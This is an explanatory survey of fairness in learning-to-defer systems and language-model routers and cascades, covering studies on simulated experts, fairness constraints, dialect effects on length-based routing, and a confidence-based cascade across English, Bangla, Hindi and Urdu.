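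The same thing can happen with two AI models. The model that is stronger on average may still be worse on one group's requests, perhaps because they are in a language that the weaker model was trained on heavily. If the weaker model gets 60 of 100 such requests right and the stronger one 55, a cascade that escalates them because the weaker model's confidence is low gives the group five fewer right answers. If the provider then raised the group's escalation rate to achieve allocation parity, the group would get even more wrong answers.

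### Three simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend without discriminating by race. Heritage Health contains insurance records, and the task is to predict whether a patient has other serious illnesses without discriminating by age. Real decisions by judges and doctors are hard to obtain, so they trained a second classifier to stand in for them and gave it information that the model lacked. On COMPAS this was whether the defendant later reoffended violently, and on Health it was the patient's main condition. The simulated decision-maker was wrong 24% of the time on COMPAS and 16% on Health, compared with 29% and 21% for the model.

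They also made two worse decision-makers. They trained the "highly biased" one to treat the groups differently. For the "inconsistent" one, they flipped 30% of the predictions for one subgroup (younger defendants on COMPAS and men on Health). If the 24% error rate applied to young defendants too, the flips would raise it to about 40% (0.7 × 24 + 0.3 × 76), well above the model's 29%.

To make the system fairer, they added a penalty for departures from equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The penalty is the average of the gaps between the groups on these two rates, measured on the decisions of the whole system, times a coefficient that sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. If the groups' false positive rates are 30% and 20% and their false negative rates are 25% and 35%, the average gap is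 ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so the penalty is 0.10 times the coefficient.

When the decision-maker was accurate, learning to defer achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than rejection learning. Most of the gain was in fairness, since the decision-maker was already accurate. When the decision-maker was biased, the deferring models often passed it fewer than 20% of COMPAS cases, and they passed the two racial groups' cases at different rates, which offset some of the bias. The rejection models passed cases in the same way to both decision-makers because their loss doesn't depend on the decision-maker.

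With the inconsistent decision-maker, the deferring models passed it more cases from the subgroup it judged well and fewer from the other. Passing up to about 40% of cases raised the system's accuracy. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate than the model. Madras and colleagues also divided each dataset into four subgroups, by race and age on COMPAS and by age and sex on Health. The most accurate deferring models also had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup, so their overall accuracy didn't come at that subgroup's expense.

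A simpler version of the method sets two thresholds on the model's score and passes every case between them. It couldn't adapt to the inconsistent decision-maker, because the score doesn't show which subgroup a case comes from, so Madras and colleagues had to let the PASS decision depend on the input as well. A cascade that escalates on the confidence margin alone has the same weakness, because the margin can show that the weaker model is unsure but not that the stronger model is bad at this kind of request.

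These results come from simulated decision-makers with an unrealistic advantage. On COMPAS, their extra information revealed the correct answer for every defendant who reoffended violently, which no judge could know in advance.

### Two fair deciders can make an unfair system

Checking the model and the decision-maker separately for fairness isn't enough. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) shows this with an example of four equally common cases, two from each group, in which the correct answer is always yes.

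| Case | Group | Model's answer | Human's answer | Best combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 2 | A | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | B | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The model and the human are each right half the time in both groups. In group A they make different mistakes, so one of them is always right, but in group B they make the same mistakes. The best combined system is therefore right on every case from group A but only half of those from group B, and any combination that is right more than half the time overall is unfair to group B. Similarly, two language models could each pass a fairness test but produce unequal results when a router combines them, if their errors overlap more in one language than in another.

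### Fairness as a training objective

The fairness condition therefore has to apply to the combined system. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, do this for a classifier that can call on several people. For each input, a deferrer assigns a weight to the classifier and to each expert, and their weighted vote determines the answer. They train the classifier and the deferrer together so that the classifier can concentrate on inputs the experts handle badly.

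They offer two fair objectives. The balanced objective adds up the average loss of each group, so a small group counts as much as a large one. The minimax objective minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, as group DRO does. They prove that with two groups, the minimax solution never has a larger gap in loss between them than the ordinary solution. Like group DRO, both objectives need group labels only in training.

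To test this, Keswani and colleagues had the system classify about 25,000 Twitter posts as offensive or not. They used software to estimate whether each post was in African-American English. They first simulated 20 experts, 15 of them less accurate on posts in African-American English and five less accurate on the other posts. They then collected labels for 1,471 of the posts from 170 paid online workers.

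| Experts | System | Accuracy, all posts | African-American English | Other posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 simulated | Classifier alone | 89% | 96% | 86% |
| | Randomly chosen committee | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| | Trained together, no fairness objective | 92% | 97% | 89% |
| | Balanced | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| | Minimax | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 170 real workers | Classifier alone | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| | Trained together, no fairness objective | 85% | 83% | 87% |
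| | Balanced | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| | Minimax | 85% | 83% | 87% |

With simulated experts, the minimax objective raised accuracy and nearly closed the gap between groups. With real workers, the fair objectives made no clear difference. Deferral improved accuracy for both groups, but less for posts in African-American English than for other posts, so a four-point lead for African-American English became a four-point deficit. The standard errors for the groups are between two and five points, so the reversal may be due to chance.

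Real workers also gave the deferrer much less to learn from, since each had labeled only 50 to 100 posts. When Keswani and colleagues limited how many opinions the system could use per post, it needed about 60 opinions to match the classifier alone.

### Equal error rates as a hard constraint

A training objective can encourage fairness but not guarantee it. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) instead require the whole system to have the same average error in every group. The system's error on a case is the deferral loss without the charge, (1 − *r*) × *m* + *r* × *d*.

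The product (1 − *r*) × *m* is hard to optimize directly because the computer must choose both *r* and *m*. Since each is 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and *m* − *r*, which standard optimization software can handle. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Limiting how often the system may defer adds one more constraint.

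Finding the best classifier and deferral rule exactly is slow on large datasets. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can reliably find a pair that does much better than a coin toss, even when some pair with straight-line boundaries would make no errors. The proof assumes that NP ≠ RP, which most computer scientists believe. On 1,000 simulated cases where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the exact program had an error of 11.2%, a faster approximation 17.8%, and the best earlier method 21.4%. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy without the fairness constraint.

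### The best rule under several constraints

Charusaie and Samadi derived the form of the most accurate rule for handing over decisions under limits on unfairness, the use of experts, or both. They start from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about choosing between two hypotheses. According to the lemma, the test that detects the most true cases at a given rate of false alarms accepts the second hypothesis when the likelihood of the data under it, divided by their likelihood under the first, exceeds a constant.

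In the generalized version, the system can take several actions on an input *x*, such as answering no, answering yes or deferring. The best rule takes the action *a* with the highest score

ψ₀(*x*, *a*) − *k*₁ψ₁(*x*, *a*) − … − *k*ₘψₘ(*x*, *a*)

Here ψ₀ is the probability that the action gives the right answer, and each of the other ψ terms measures how much the action adds to one of the limited quantities. Each *k* is a weight that is the same for every input and is set so that the system just meets the corresponding limit.

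Suppose a lender must approve two equally large groups at similar rates. The score for approving someone falls by 2*k* if their group has more approvals and rises by 2*k* if it has fewer. (The 2 is 1 divided by each group's share of applicants.) The score for deferring changes by the same amount times the probability that the human will approve. The table shows the scores for an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying, when *k* is 0.05 and the human would be right with probability 0.55 and approve with probability 0.80.

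| Action | No constraint | Applicant from group with more approvals | Applicant from group with fewer approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.48 | **0.48** | 0.48 |
| Approve | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Defer to human | **0.55** | 0.47 | **0.63** |

Without the fairness constraint, the system sends the application to the human whichever group the applicant belongs to. With it, the system refuses the application if the applicant is in the group with more approvals, and sends it to the human if the applicant is in the other group. The decision to defer depends on the human's tendency to approve, so an engineer can't make the classifier fair first and add a deferral rule afterward.

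The best rule sometimes has to choose at random. When experts can take only a limited number of cases, finding the best rule without randomness is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large instance quickly. The problem resembles packing a knapsack, where each case has a value (the accuracy gained by deferring it) and a weight (its share of all cases), and the best set may not use the full capacity. Deferring borderline cases with some probability makes the problem easy, because the knapsack can then hold a fraction of an item. As a result, two identical cases may get different decision-makers.

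Charusaie and Samadi first tested an algorithm based on the rule, using 1,000 COMPAS cases that real people had judged from written descriptions. It reduced the difference in positive predictions between white and non-white defendants more than Madras and colleagues' method and another baseline did, though it wasn't always more accurate when fairness was set aside. They then predicted income from 1.6 million rows of US census survey data (ACSIncome), with a simulated expert who was right 85% of the time for white people and 60% for everyone else. The algorithm kept violations of equalized odds within the chosen limits on new data, and accuracy rose as they loosened the limits.

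The theorem also covers two language models. Suppose a provider limits how many requests it escalates and how far accuracy for a better-served group A may exceed accuracy for a worse-served group B. Let *p* be the weaker model's chance of answering a request correctly and *q* the stronger model's. If the groups are equally large, the best rule escalates when

(1 − 2*k*) × (*q* − *p*) > β for group A, and (1 + 2*k*) × (*q* − *p*) > β for group B

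where β is the price of an escalation and *k* is the price of the accuracy gap. If β is 0.06 and *k* is 0.1, a request from A needs an expected gain of more than 7.5 percentage points to reach the stronger model, while one from B needs more than 5. If the stronger model would do worse on B's request, the gain is negative and the request stays with the weaker model.

If *k* is above 0.5, the factor for group A becomes negative, and the system starts sending A's requests to the model that is more likely to get them wrong. A very strict limit on the gap can require this. In the first section's example, B stayed behind A even when every request was escalated, so exact equality would have required giving A worse answers. The minimax objective avoids this because making the better-served group worse off never reduces the highest loss.

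The rule also needs each person's group when it decides, or at least the probability of membership given the input. If nobody has recorded the group, a router would have to guess it, which Octadion and colleagues advise against. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also raises a privacy problem, since patterns of deferral in a loan system could reveal demographic information. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) uses a method that, like that of Keswani and colleagues, doesn't need group labels when deciding.

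### Systems that learn from their own answers

All these methods assume that the training data contain correct answers. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, consider a company that has no such answers, so the employees who handle deferred cases also supply the training labels. The system treats its combined answer as correct and gives more weight to employees who agreed with it.

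Suppose three quarters of the experts are always right on group A but guess on group B, and the other quarter are always right on B but guess on A. A randomly chosen expert is right 87.5% of the time on A and 62.5% on B, a gap of 25 percentage points. The 2022 paper proves that further training of this kind does not shrink the gap.

The paper proposes starting with some knowledge of which experts suit which group. For example, a company could ask content moderators which dialects they speak and at first send them posts in those dialects. In a test with 40 simulated moderators, 30 were 30 points less accurate on African-American English, and the other 10 were 30 points less accurate on standard English. The paper reports that a majority vote of five randomly chosen moderators was right on 66% of posts in standard English and 87% of posts in African-American English. These figures are almost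 certainly swapped, since the simulated accuracies imply about 88% for standard English and 66% for African-American English.

On that reading, identifying two suitable moderators per dialect raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on African-American English and from 87% to 88% on standard English, which narrowed the gap from 21 points to 16. The gap narrowed further as the system started with a larger number of suitable moderators.

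A router can get into the same loop if its builders retrain it by treating the stronger model's answers as correct. Where the stronger model is wrong about a group's requests, the router would still learn to escalate them, and the training data would show no errors.

### Decision-makers who change

Learning to defer also assumes that the decision-maker's accuracy stays the same whatever the system sends. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with people. They first showed that three common deferral methods defer a far larger share of rare cases than of common ones. On chest X-rays where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training data, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of that class while deferring 10% of all cases.

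They then asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some saw a balanced mix, and others saw mostly one type. The second group was less accurate on the more common type, whichever type it was. Exploratory analyses suggest that people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves when the same answer keeps coming up. A deferral rule that looks best based on the expert's past accuracy can therefore make the expert less accurate once it is in use.

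A language model that handles each request separately shouldn't have this problem. But providers replace their models often, and a rule fitted to one version's mistakes may be wrong for the next. Keswani and colleagues raised the same issue in 2021 for human experts, since replacing one may mean retraining the system.

### Deferral theory applied to language models

Recent theory treats routing as deferral among several existing models, with only the router trained. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, define the loss from sending a request to a model as 1 if its answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus a penalty for computation. Training the router minimizes the total loss. They found that routers trained this way tend to favor whichever model is best on most requests and to overlook specialists. This could hurt a minority of users if a specialist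 is the only model that handles their language well.

Their remedy, MILD, gives each model its own margin in training, so that models that are rarely the best choice still influence the router. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, MILD sent questions to small models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters when those were good enough, while the earlier methods overused expensive general models. MILD's costs have no term for groups of users, so a lower total could still leave one group worse off. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) also proposes using deferral among language models but leaves constraints like those of Charusaie and Samadi to future work.

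Adding fairness constraints to such a router would require graded answers from every model, not just a record of which model should have answered. Charusaie and Samadi prove that reducing the grades to a single "defer" or "don't defer" label can lose essential information. Two situations can produce identical labels even though the best rule for the first errs at most a third of the time in the first and two thirds of the time in the second.

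These grades are easy to get for exam questions but hard for open-ended chat, where a request for advice or a poem has no answer key. The provider has to rely on users' votes or another model's ratings, and either may be less reliable for some dialects or languages than for others. A fairness constraint computed from those ratings would equalize the ratings but could leave the real gap in quality unchanged.

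## A router that reads short questions as easy: tests on dialect and learner English

The simplest routers estimate how hard a request is from its wording and need no graded answers. Two people who ask the same question in different varieties of English can therefore get different models. Koul measured how often this happens to writers of African American English, Indian English and learner English.

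### How the test router decides

Koul built a router that gives each text a complexity score and uses it to choose among three models. Texts that score below the 33rd percentile of a reference set of standard English texts go to the weakest model, those above the 66th percentile go to the strongest, and the rest go to the model in between. If a third of the reference questions have fewer than eight tokens, a seven-token question goes to the weakest model however hard it is.

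Koul tried four scores. The first is the number of tokens. The second, syntactic depth, is the length of the longest chain of words that depend on one another grammatically. The other two are old readability formulas. The Flesch-Kincaid grade rises with words per sentence and syllables per word, and the Gunning fog index rises with words per sentence and the share of long words.

The largest set of texts came from a public collection of learners' English writing in which annotators had corrected each sentence, so each original could be paired with a correction that had the same content. For a tighter comparison, Koul took 300 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and rewrote them in African American English and Indian English with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies a dialect's grammatical rules to standard English. An AI judge removed the questions whose meaning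 had changed, which left 279. The table shows what the router did when it scored texts by length.

| Texts compared with their standard English versions | Pairs | Sent to a weaker model | Sent to a stronger model | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | 37,704 | 1,272 (3.4%) | 474 (1.3%) | 95.4% |
| Native speakers' sentences | 988 | 20 (2.0%) | 7 (0.7%) | 97.3% |
| Questions in African American English | 279 | 68 (24%) | 42 (15%) | 61% |
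| Questions in Indian English | 279 | 101 (36%) | 34 (12%) | 52% |

Downgrades outnumbered upgrades in every row by more than chance would explain. The percentages are much higher for the rewritten questions than for the learners' sentences, but much of that difference probably comes from the test material. Google questions are short and nearly uniform in length, so the router's cut-offs are close together and one missing word can move a question across a cut-off.

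The rewriting program also exaggerates dialect features. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program applies uncommon dialect rules more often than speakers do, to stress-test models, and *DiaLLM* (2026) warns that the program's output may be stereotyped or overgeneralized. The 24% and 36% rates are therefore poor estimates of how often real speakers would lose the better model. On the learners' sentences, which are real, the router chose the same model for more than 95% of pairs. Koul accepts that the rates depend on the material and defends only the direction of the effect and its cause.

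The cause may not be specific to learner English. Koul calls the effect much weaker in native speakers' sentences, but downgrades outnumbered upgrades there by 2.9 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 for learners. Only 27 native sentences changed models, so the ratio is rough, but it still suggests that correcting a sentence tends to lengthen it, whoever wrote it. If so, a native speaker who types in a hurry and skips words would run into the same flaw.

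### Dropped words

Koul traces the downgrades to missing function words, the short grammatical words such as "the", "did" and "of". African American English allows "when X air" for "when did X air", and second-language writers often leave out articles and prepositions. Without these words, the question has the same meaning but fewer tokens, so the router scores it as easier.

The other three scores do not show this pattern, and some reverse it. Under Flesch-Kincaid, 1,147 learner sentences went to a weaker model and 2,194 to a stronger one. For Indian English, the counts were 11 and 51. Syntactic depth and Gunning fog also upgraded learners' sentences more often than they downgraded them, and neither had a significant effect on the rewritten questions.

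The Flesch-Kincaid formula shows how this can happen. The grade is 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59. "When did the Titanic sink" has five words and seven syllables, which gives a grade of 2.9. Without "the" it has four words and six syllables, and the grade rises to 3.7 because the increase in average word length outweighs the drop in sentence length. Koul adds that learners' missing punctuation also inflates these scores.

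Even with the length score, the direction of the effect depends on the dialect and the kind of text. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) ran Multi-VALUE on sentences from question-and-answer conversations and counted tokens. Indian English came out shorter than standard English, as in Koul's test, but African American English came out longer. A length-based router would tend to send the African American English texts to a stronger model. Koul's result for Indian English is therefore the better supported of the two dialect results.

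### What the downgrades cost

Koul asked three models all 279 questions in all three versions and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference fact. Koul ran the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a phone.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7% | 19.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.9% | 32.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus | 60.2% | 52.3% | 48.4% |

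These gaps are model bias, because each row covers a single model. Claude Opus answered 168 questions correctly in standard English, 146 in African American English and 135 in Indian English, and both drops are statistically significant. Among the smaller models, only the 8B model's drop on Indian English is significant. Koul concludes that the bias gets stronger as models become more capable. A simpler explanation is that a model's score can't fall much if it answers only one question in five correctly to begin with.

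The measured routing harm was close to zero. On African American English, the models the router picked scored 43.0%, and those it would have picked for the standard versions scored 42.3%. On Indian English, the scores were 34.1% and 34.8%. Neither difference is significant.

Koul describes these percentages as results for the downgraded questions, but no whole number of right answers out of 68 or 101 gives them. Out of 279 questions, they correspond to 120 right answers against 118 and 95 against 97. The comparison therefore seems to cover every question, including the upgraded ones, and the net effect of routing was two more right answers in one dialect and two fewer in the other.

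This test could easily have missed a real harm of plausible size. African American English had 26 more downgrades than upgrades, and moving down one model lowers accuracy on those questions by about 17 points. If the questions that moved were typical and each moved one step, the expected loss is about four right answers. The same calculation gives about ten for Indian English. The reported p-values imply that only about 16 answers in African American English and 36 in Indian English changed between right and wrong. With so few changes, losses of four and ten would not have been significant either.

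The null result makes a loss of ten percentage points from routing very unlikely on short factual questions, but a loss of two to four points remains possible. The result is also weak evidence about longer or more varied work, where a downgrade could send a hard programming task to a model that can't do it. Koul says the short, uniform questions probably explain the null result and calls for a test with more varied lengths.

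Koul, the paper's only author, says the judge that checked the rewritten questions was not one of the routed models, but the paper calls both the judge and a routed model "Claude Opus" and gives no version for either. If they were the same model, the judge would have kept only dialect questions that the routed model understood, so the measured model bias should be too small, if anything.

### Dialect gaps in other models

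Other work confirms the model bias but mostly finds smaller gaps. Yang tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in standard and African American English. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reasoned step by step, it scored 91.1% on the standard versions and 88.0% on the African American English versions. All eight models lost accuracy overall, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. The gap didn't grow steadily with model size. With step-by-step reasoning, the larger Llama model lost less accuracy than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen model lost more.

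Pan and colleagues used Multi-VALUE to rewrite three sets of multiple-choice questions in six varieties of English. On questions rewritten in African American English, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 20%, comes from counting only the questions a model had already answered correctly in standard English, so its score on them could only fall.

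Their more useful finding is that dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while dropping "is" or "are" before a noun phrase did. Dropping the verb alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where that rule applied. A length score can't distinguish these cases, since each removes a word. Either omission may therefore send a question to the weaker model, though only dropping the verb tends to make the question harder for that model.

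### What routers in use measure

Koul calls length the most common routing signal. Several systems whose scoring is public use it, but few rely on it alone. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing* documents a configurable router whose default scorer adds up seven signals. Token count has a weight of 0.10 out of 1.00 and matters only when a prompt has fewer than 15 tokens or more than 400. Questions like Koul's would mostly have fewer than 15 tokens in every dialect, so the length signal would usually score the versions the same. Code-related words have the largest weight, 0.30. The scorer also treats phrases such as "what is" as signs of a simple request. A speaker who drops "is" wouldn't type that phrase, which might work in the speaker's favor.

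*EffGen* (2026) scores complexity from five factors and gives length the lowest weight, 0.15, because wordiness doesn't always mean difficulty. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) reports that production systems combine several signals and notes that a short prompt can be hard. vLLM Semantic Router's *Context Routing Tutorial* routes by length alone, with cut-offs at 4,000 and 32,000 tokens. With cut-offs that high, a few missing words almost never change which model a question goes to, but everyone with a short, hard question gets the smallest model.

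Koul's finding therefore applies most directly to a router with narrow length bands. Such a router would be easy to build, but none of these documents describes one.

### Trained routers choose by topic

Routers trained on records of past answers seem to depend mainly on what a request is about. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* tested two commercial routers from Amazon and three routers trained on people's votes between chatbot answers. Most of the requests were chosen to be easy enough for the weaker model to answer as well as the stronger one. The table shows the share that each router sent to the stronger model.

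| Router | Easy programming problems | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization (trained on votes) | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| BERT classifier (trained on votes) | 100% | 98% | 93.8% | 45% |
| Language model classifier (trained on votes) | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 55% |
| Amazon's router for Meta models | 24% | 70% | 65.3% | 75% |
| Amazon's router for Anthropic models | 7% | 64% | 79.5% | 70% |

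The paper concludes that the commercial routers share the limits of the trained ones. The table supports this only in part, since Amazon's routers sent around two thirds of the simple arithmetic to the stronger model but kept most of the easy programming problems on the weaker one. The models in the test date from 2024.

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, found the same weakness in six commercial routers, which they tested in August 2026 on 800 questions from 17 benchmarks. When a router sent two questions of different difficulty to models of different ability, the harder question went to the more capable model at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the routers sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to the same model. None did better than choosing at random between two good models at the same cost.

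Routing by topic might protect dialect speakers from the length flaw, because questions that omit "the" or "did" usually keep the words that reveal their topic. But if the router relies on keywords, a learner who describes a programming problem without knowing its technical name could get the weaker model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, adding mathematical or coding keywords to requests about other subjects changed the chosen model 98% of the time.

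### Would learned routers share the flaw?

A trained router can use prompt length as an input. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) describes a learned estimator that uses 44 statistics about a prompt, including its length. Whether it would penalize dialect depends on what it learns about short prompts from its training data. None of the tests of learned routers described here compared dialects.

The nearest evidence comes from tests with garbled text. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) corrupted 30% of the characters in each request, and routed accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Its tests with rewritten requests reused the scores of the models' answers to the originals, so any loss came from the routing alone. But the reported losses are averages over all requests, and typing errors may be a poor stand-in for dialect. In Yang's tests, African American English lowered language models' accuracy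 by 3.1 points, while random character errors and translation lowered it by at most 1.2. *RouterArena* (2025), a public ranking of routers, also scores robustness to rewording, but its grammar test rewrites requests into polished English, the opposite of what a dialect speaker or a learner types.

Learned routers could also detect dialect directly. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of nine language models, and it distinguished African American English from standard English more than 99% of the time. Some routers, including one that Wang and colleagues built, predict difficulty from this kind of activation.

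Most routers aim to spend money where the stronger model adds the most, so a router that recognized dialect might not send more dialect requests to the stronger model, even though the weaker one handles them worse. In Koul's results, moving from the 8B model to Claude Opus raised accuracy by 28 points in standard English, 23 in Indian English and 20 in African American English. With 279 questions, the differences between these gains may be due to chance. If they are real, a router trained to get the most right answers for its budget would send the standard English questions to the stronger model first, and removing length from its inputs wouldn't change that.

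## A confidence-based cascade in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu

A cascade decides whether to pass a question to a stronger model after the weaker one has answered, so it doesn't have to estimate difficulty from the question's wording. It relies on the weaker model's confidence, which may be a better guide in some languages than in others. Hossen and colleagues measured the consequences in four languages, using the confidence margin from the first section (the probability of the model's top answer minus that of its second choice).

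### Four ways to spend the same budget

The study tested three pairs of small open models, each from a single family: Qwen3 (1.7 and 4 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion). All six models answered the same multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Each language had 900 reading-comprehension questions (Belebele), 204 short texts to sort by topic (SIB-200) and 658 academic questions that test knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite). The academic questions have up to ten options, so guessing gets about 10% right. With 1,762 questions per language, the six models made 42,288 predictions in total.

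Since both models of a pair answered every question, the results of any escalation policy can be worked out afterward. Hossen and colleagues compared four policies with the same budget, usually half of all questions:

- Global confidence ranking puts the questions from all four languages in one list and escalates those with the smallest margins.
- Equal-quota routing makes a separate list for each language and escalates the same share of each.
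- Random routing ignores confidence. The reported figure is the average of 100 random draws.
- The oracle uses the correct answers to escalate the questions that gain most from the stronger model. No real system could do this, but it shows how much a perfect choice would achieve.

A live service can't rank questions that haven't arrived yet, so it would approximate the global ranking with one fixed cut-off on the margin, and the equal quotas with a separate cut-off for each language.

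### When low confidence finds the right questions

Hossen and colleagues used a score called AUC to test whether low confidence picks out the questions that only the stronger model gets right. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question that escalation would correct has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that it wouldn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the three pairs, the AUC was 0.705 on topic classification, 0.612 on reading and 0.510 on the academic questions.

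The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four languages, with half of the questions escalated.

| Task | Pair | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Global confidence ranking | Points above random | Oracle | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Qwen3 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 83.2 | +3.5 | 87.9 | 0.801 |
| | Gemma 3 | 53.6 | 86.2 | 72.2 | +2.5 | 88.7 | 0.609 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 57.4 | 83.2 | 76.0 | +5.6 | 88.0 | 0.704 |
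| Reading | Qwen3 | 48.7 | 74.5 | 66.3 | +4.7 | 79.4 | 0.673 |
| | Gemma 3 | 39.0 | 71.6 | 58.0 | +2.7 | 78.3 | 0.589 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 36.9 | 63.5 | 51.6 | +1.4 | 72.4 | 0.574 |
| Academic | Qwen3 | 20.8 | 29.3 | 24.9 | −0.2 | 36.2 | 0.499 |
| | Gemma 3 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 19.9 | −1.0 | 33.7 | 0.488 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 20.3 | +1.1 | 32.7 | 0.544 |

The cascade worked best with Qwen3 on topics. Sending every question to the stronger model would have raised accuracy by 9.1 points, and the cascade gained 8.0 of those points by sending it half the questions. With Gemma 3 on the academic questions, sending half gained only 4.1 of a possible 10.2 points. Random routing would be expected to gain more, though the shortfall may be due to chance.

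The oracle beats the stronger model used alone in every row, because it leaves the weaker model the questions that only it gets right. Even where routing by confidence works, it falls well short of the oracle, by 13 points with Qwen3 on reading.

### Confident and wrong

On the academic questions, the weaker models were often wrong when they were most confident. Among the fifth of questions with the largest confidence margins, Qwen3's weaker model got 63% wrong, Gemma 3's 77% and Llama 3.2's 86%. A cascade does not escalate these questions to the stronger model at any sensible budget.

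Llama 3.2's error rate among its most confident answers was about the same as its 85% error rate on all the academic questions, so a large margin did not indicate whether an answer was right. Qwen3's margins were somewhat informative, since its error rate was 79% overall and 63% among its most confident answers, but its AUC was still at chance. Some questions that are hard for the weaker model are also too hard for the stronger one, so escalating them wastes the call. Both models in a pair were wrong on 64% to 67% of the academic questions, compared with 21% to 28% of the reading questions and 11% to 12% of the topics.

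The stronger models corrected errors on 15% to 18% of all the academic questions, and the oracle reached 33% to 36% accuracy by finding those questions. The margin didn't identify them. Larger commercial models had the same problem in Yao and colleagues' tests, where they made confident errors on XNLI.

### Which languages reached the stronger model

When all four languages shared one ranking, escalation rates differed between languages in all nine combinations of task and model pair. At the 50% budget, the gap between the most and the least escalated language ranged from 3 to 30 points. English had the lowest rate in five combinations, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

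The 30-point gap came from Qwen3 on reading. Of the 1,800 questions that the ranking escalated, 255 were in English, 498 in Bangla, 519 in Urdu and 528 in Hindi. English speakers needed the help less, though they might call that split unfair. The weaker model got 72% of the English questions right and 39% to 43% of the questions in the other languages. Moving every question to the stronger model would have raised accuracy by 16 points in English and by 27 to 30 points in the other languages.

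Llama 3.2 on reading had a similar gap of 26 points, with 42% of English questions escalated, again the lowest rate, and 68% of Bangla questions. This allocation is much harder to defend, because English stood to gain 36 points from the stronger model and Bangla only 23. Urdu stood to gain 24 points, and the weaker model handled it about as badly as Bangla, but only 48% of Urdu questions were escalated. An auditor who looked only at escalation rates would find nearly the same gap in both cascades, with English lowest each time. The auditor would also need each language's gain from escalation to see that the earlier cascade sent help where it was useful and this one largely didn't.

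Equal quotas remove the escalation gap by design. The next table averages the results over all nine combinations, again at the 50% budget.

| Language | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Escalation rate, global ranking | Routed accuracy, global ranking | Routed accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.0% | 69.5% | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 36.6% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
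| Hindi | 39.7% | 58.6% | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 35.6% | 56.5% | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

English gained 1.35 points from equal quotas, and the other three languages lost between 0.26 and 0.56 points each. Accuracy over all four languages barely changed. Equal quotas and the global ranking were statistically indistinguishable in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Qwen3, with the global ranking 0.69 points better on reading and equal quotas 0.38 points better on the academic questions.

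The total stays the same because escalating a question helps about as much in one language as in another. On average, equal quotas moved 6 of every 100 English questions to the stronger model, which added about 22 right answers per 100 extra calls. The calls taken from the other languages had added about 20 per 100.

### Who pays

Hossen and colleagues conclude that the global ranking most clearly harms English, though they stress that the language most affected varies with the task and the model. They compare each language's results with what it would have got under equal quotas. Urdu loses slightly more than English when the comparison is with the stronger model alone, which is how routing harm has been measured so far. On that measure, the global ranking lowers Urdu by 8.6 points, English by 8.4, and Bangla and Hindi by about 7 each. Equal quotas cut the English loss to 7.0 and raise the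 Urdu loss to 9.0.

Both losses are small compared with the model bias. If the stronger model had answered everything, English would still have led Urdu by 13 points. The gap is 13.2 points under the global ranking and 14.9 under equal quotas.

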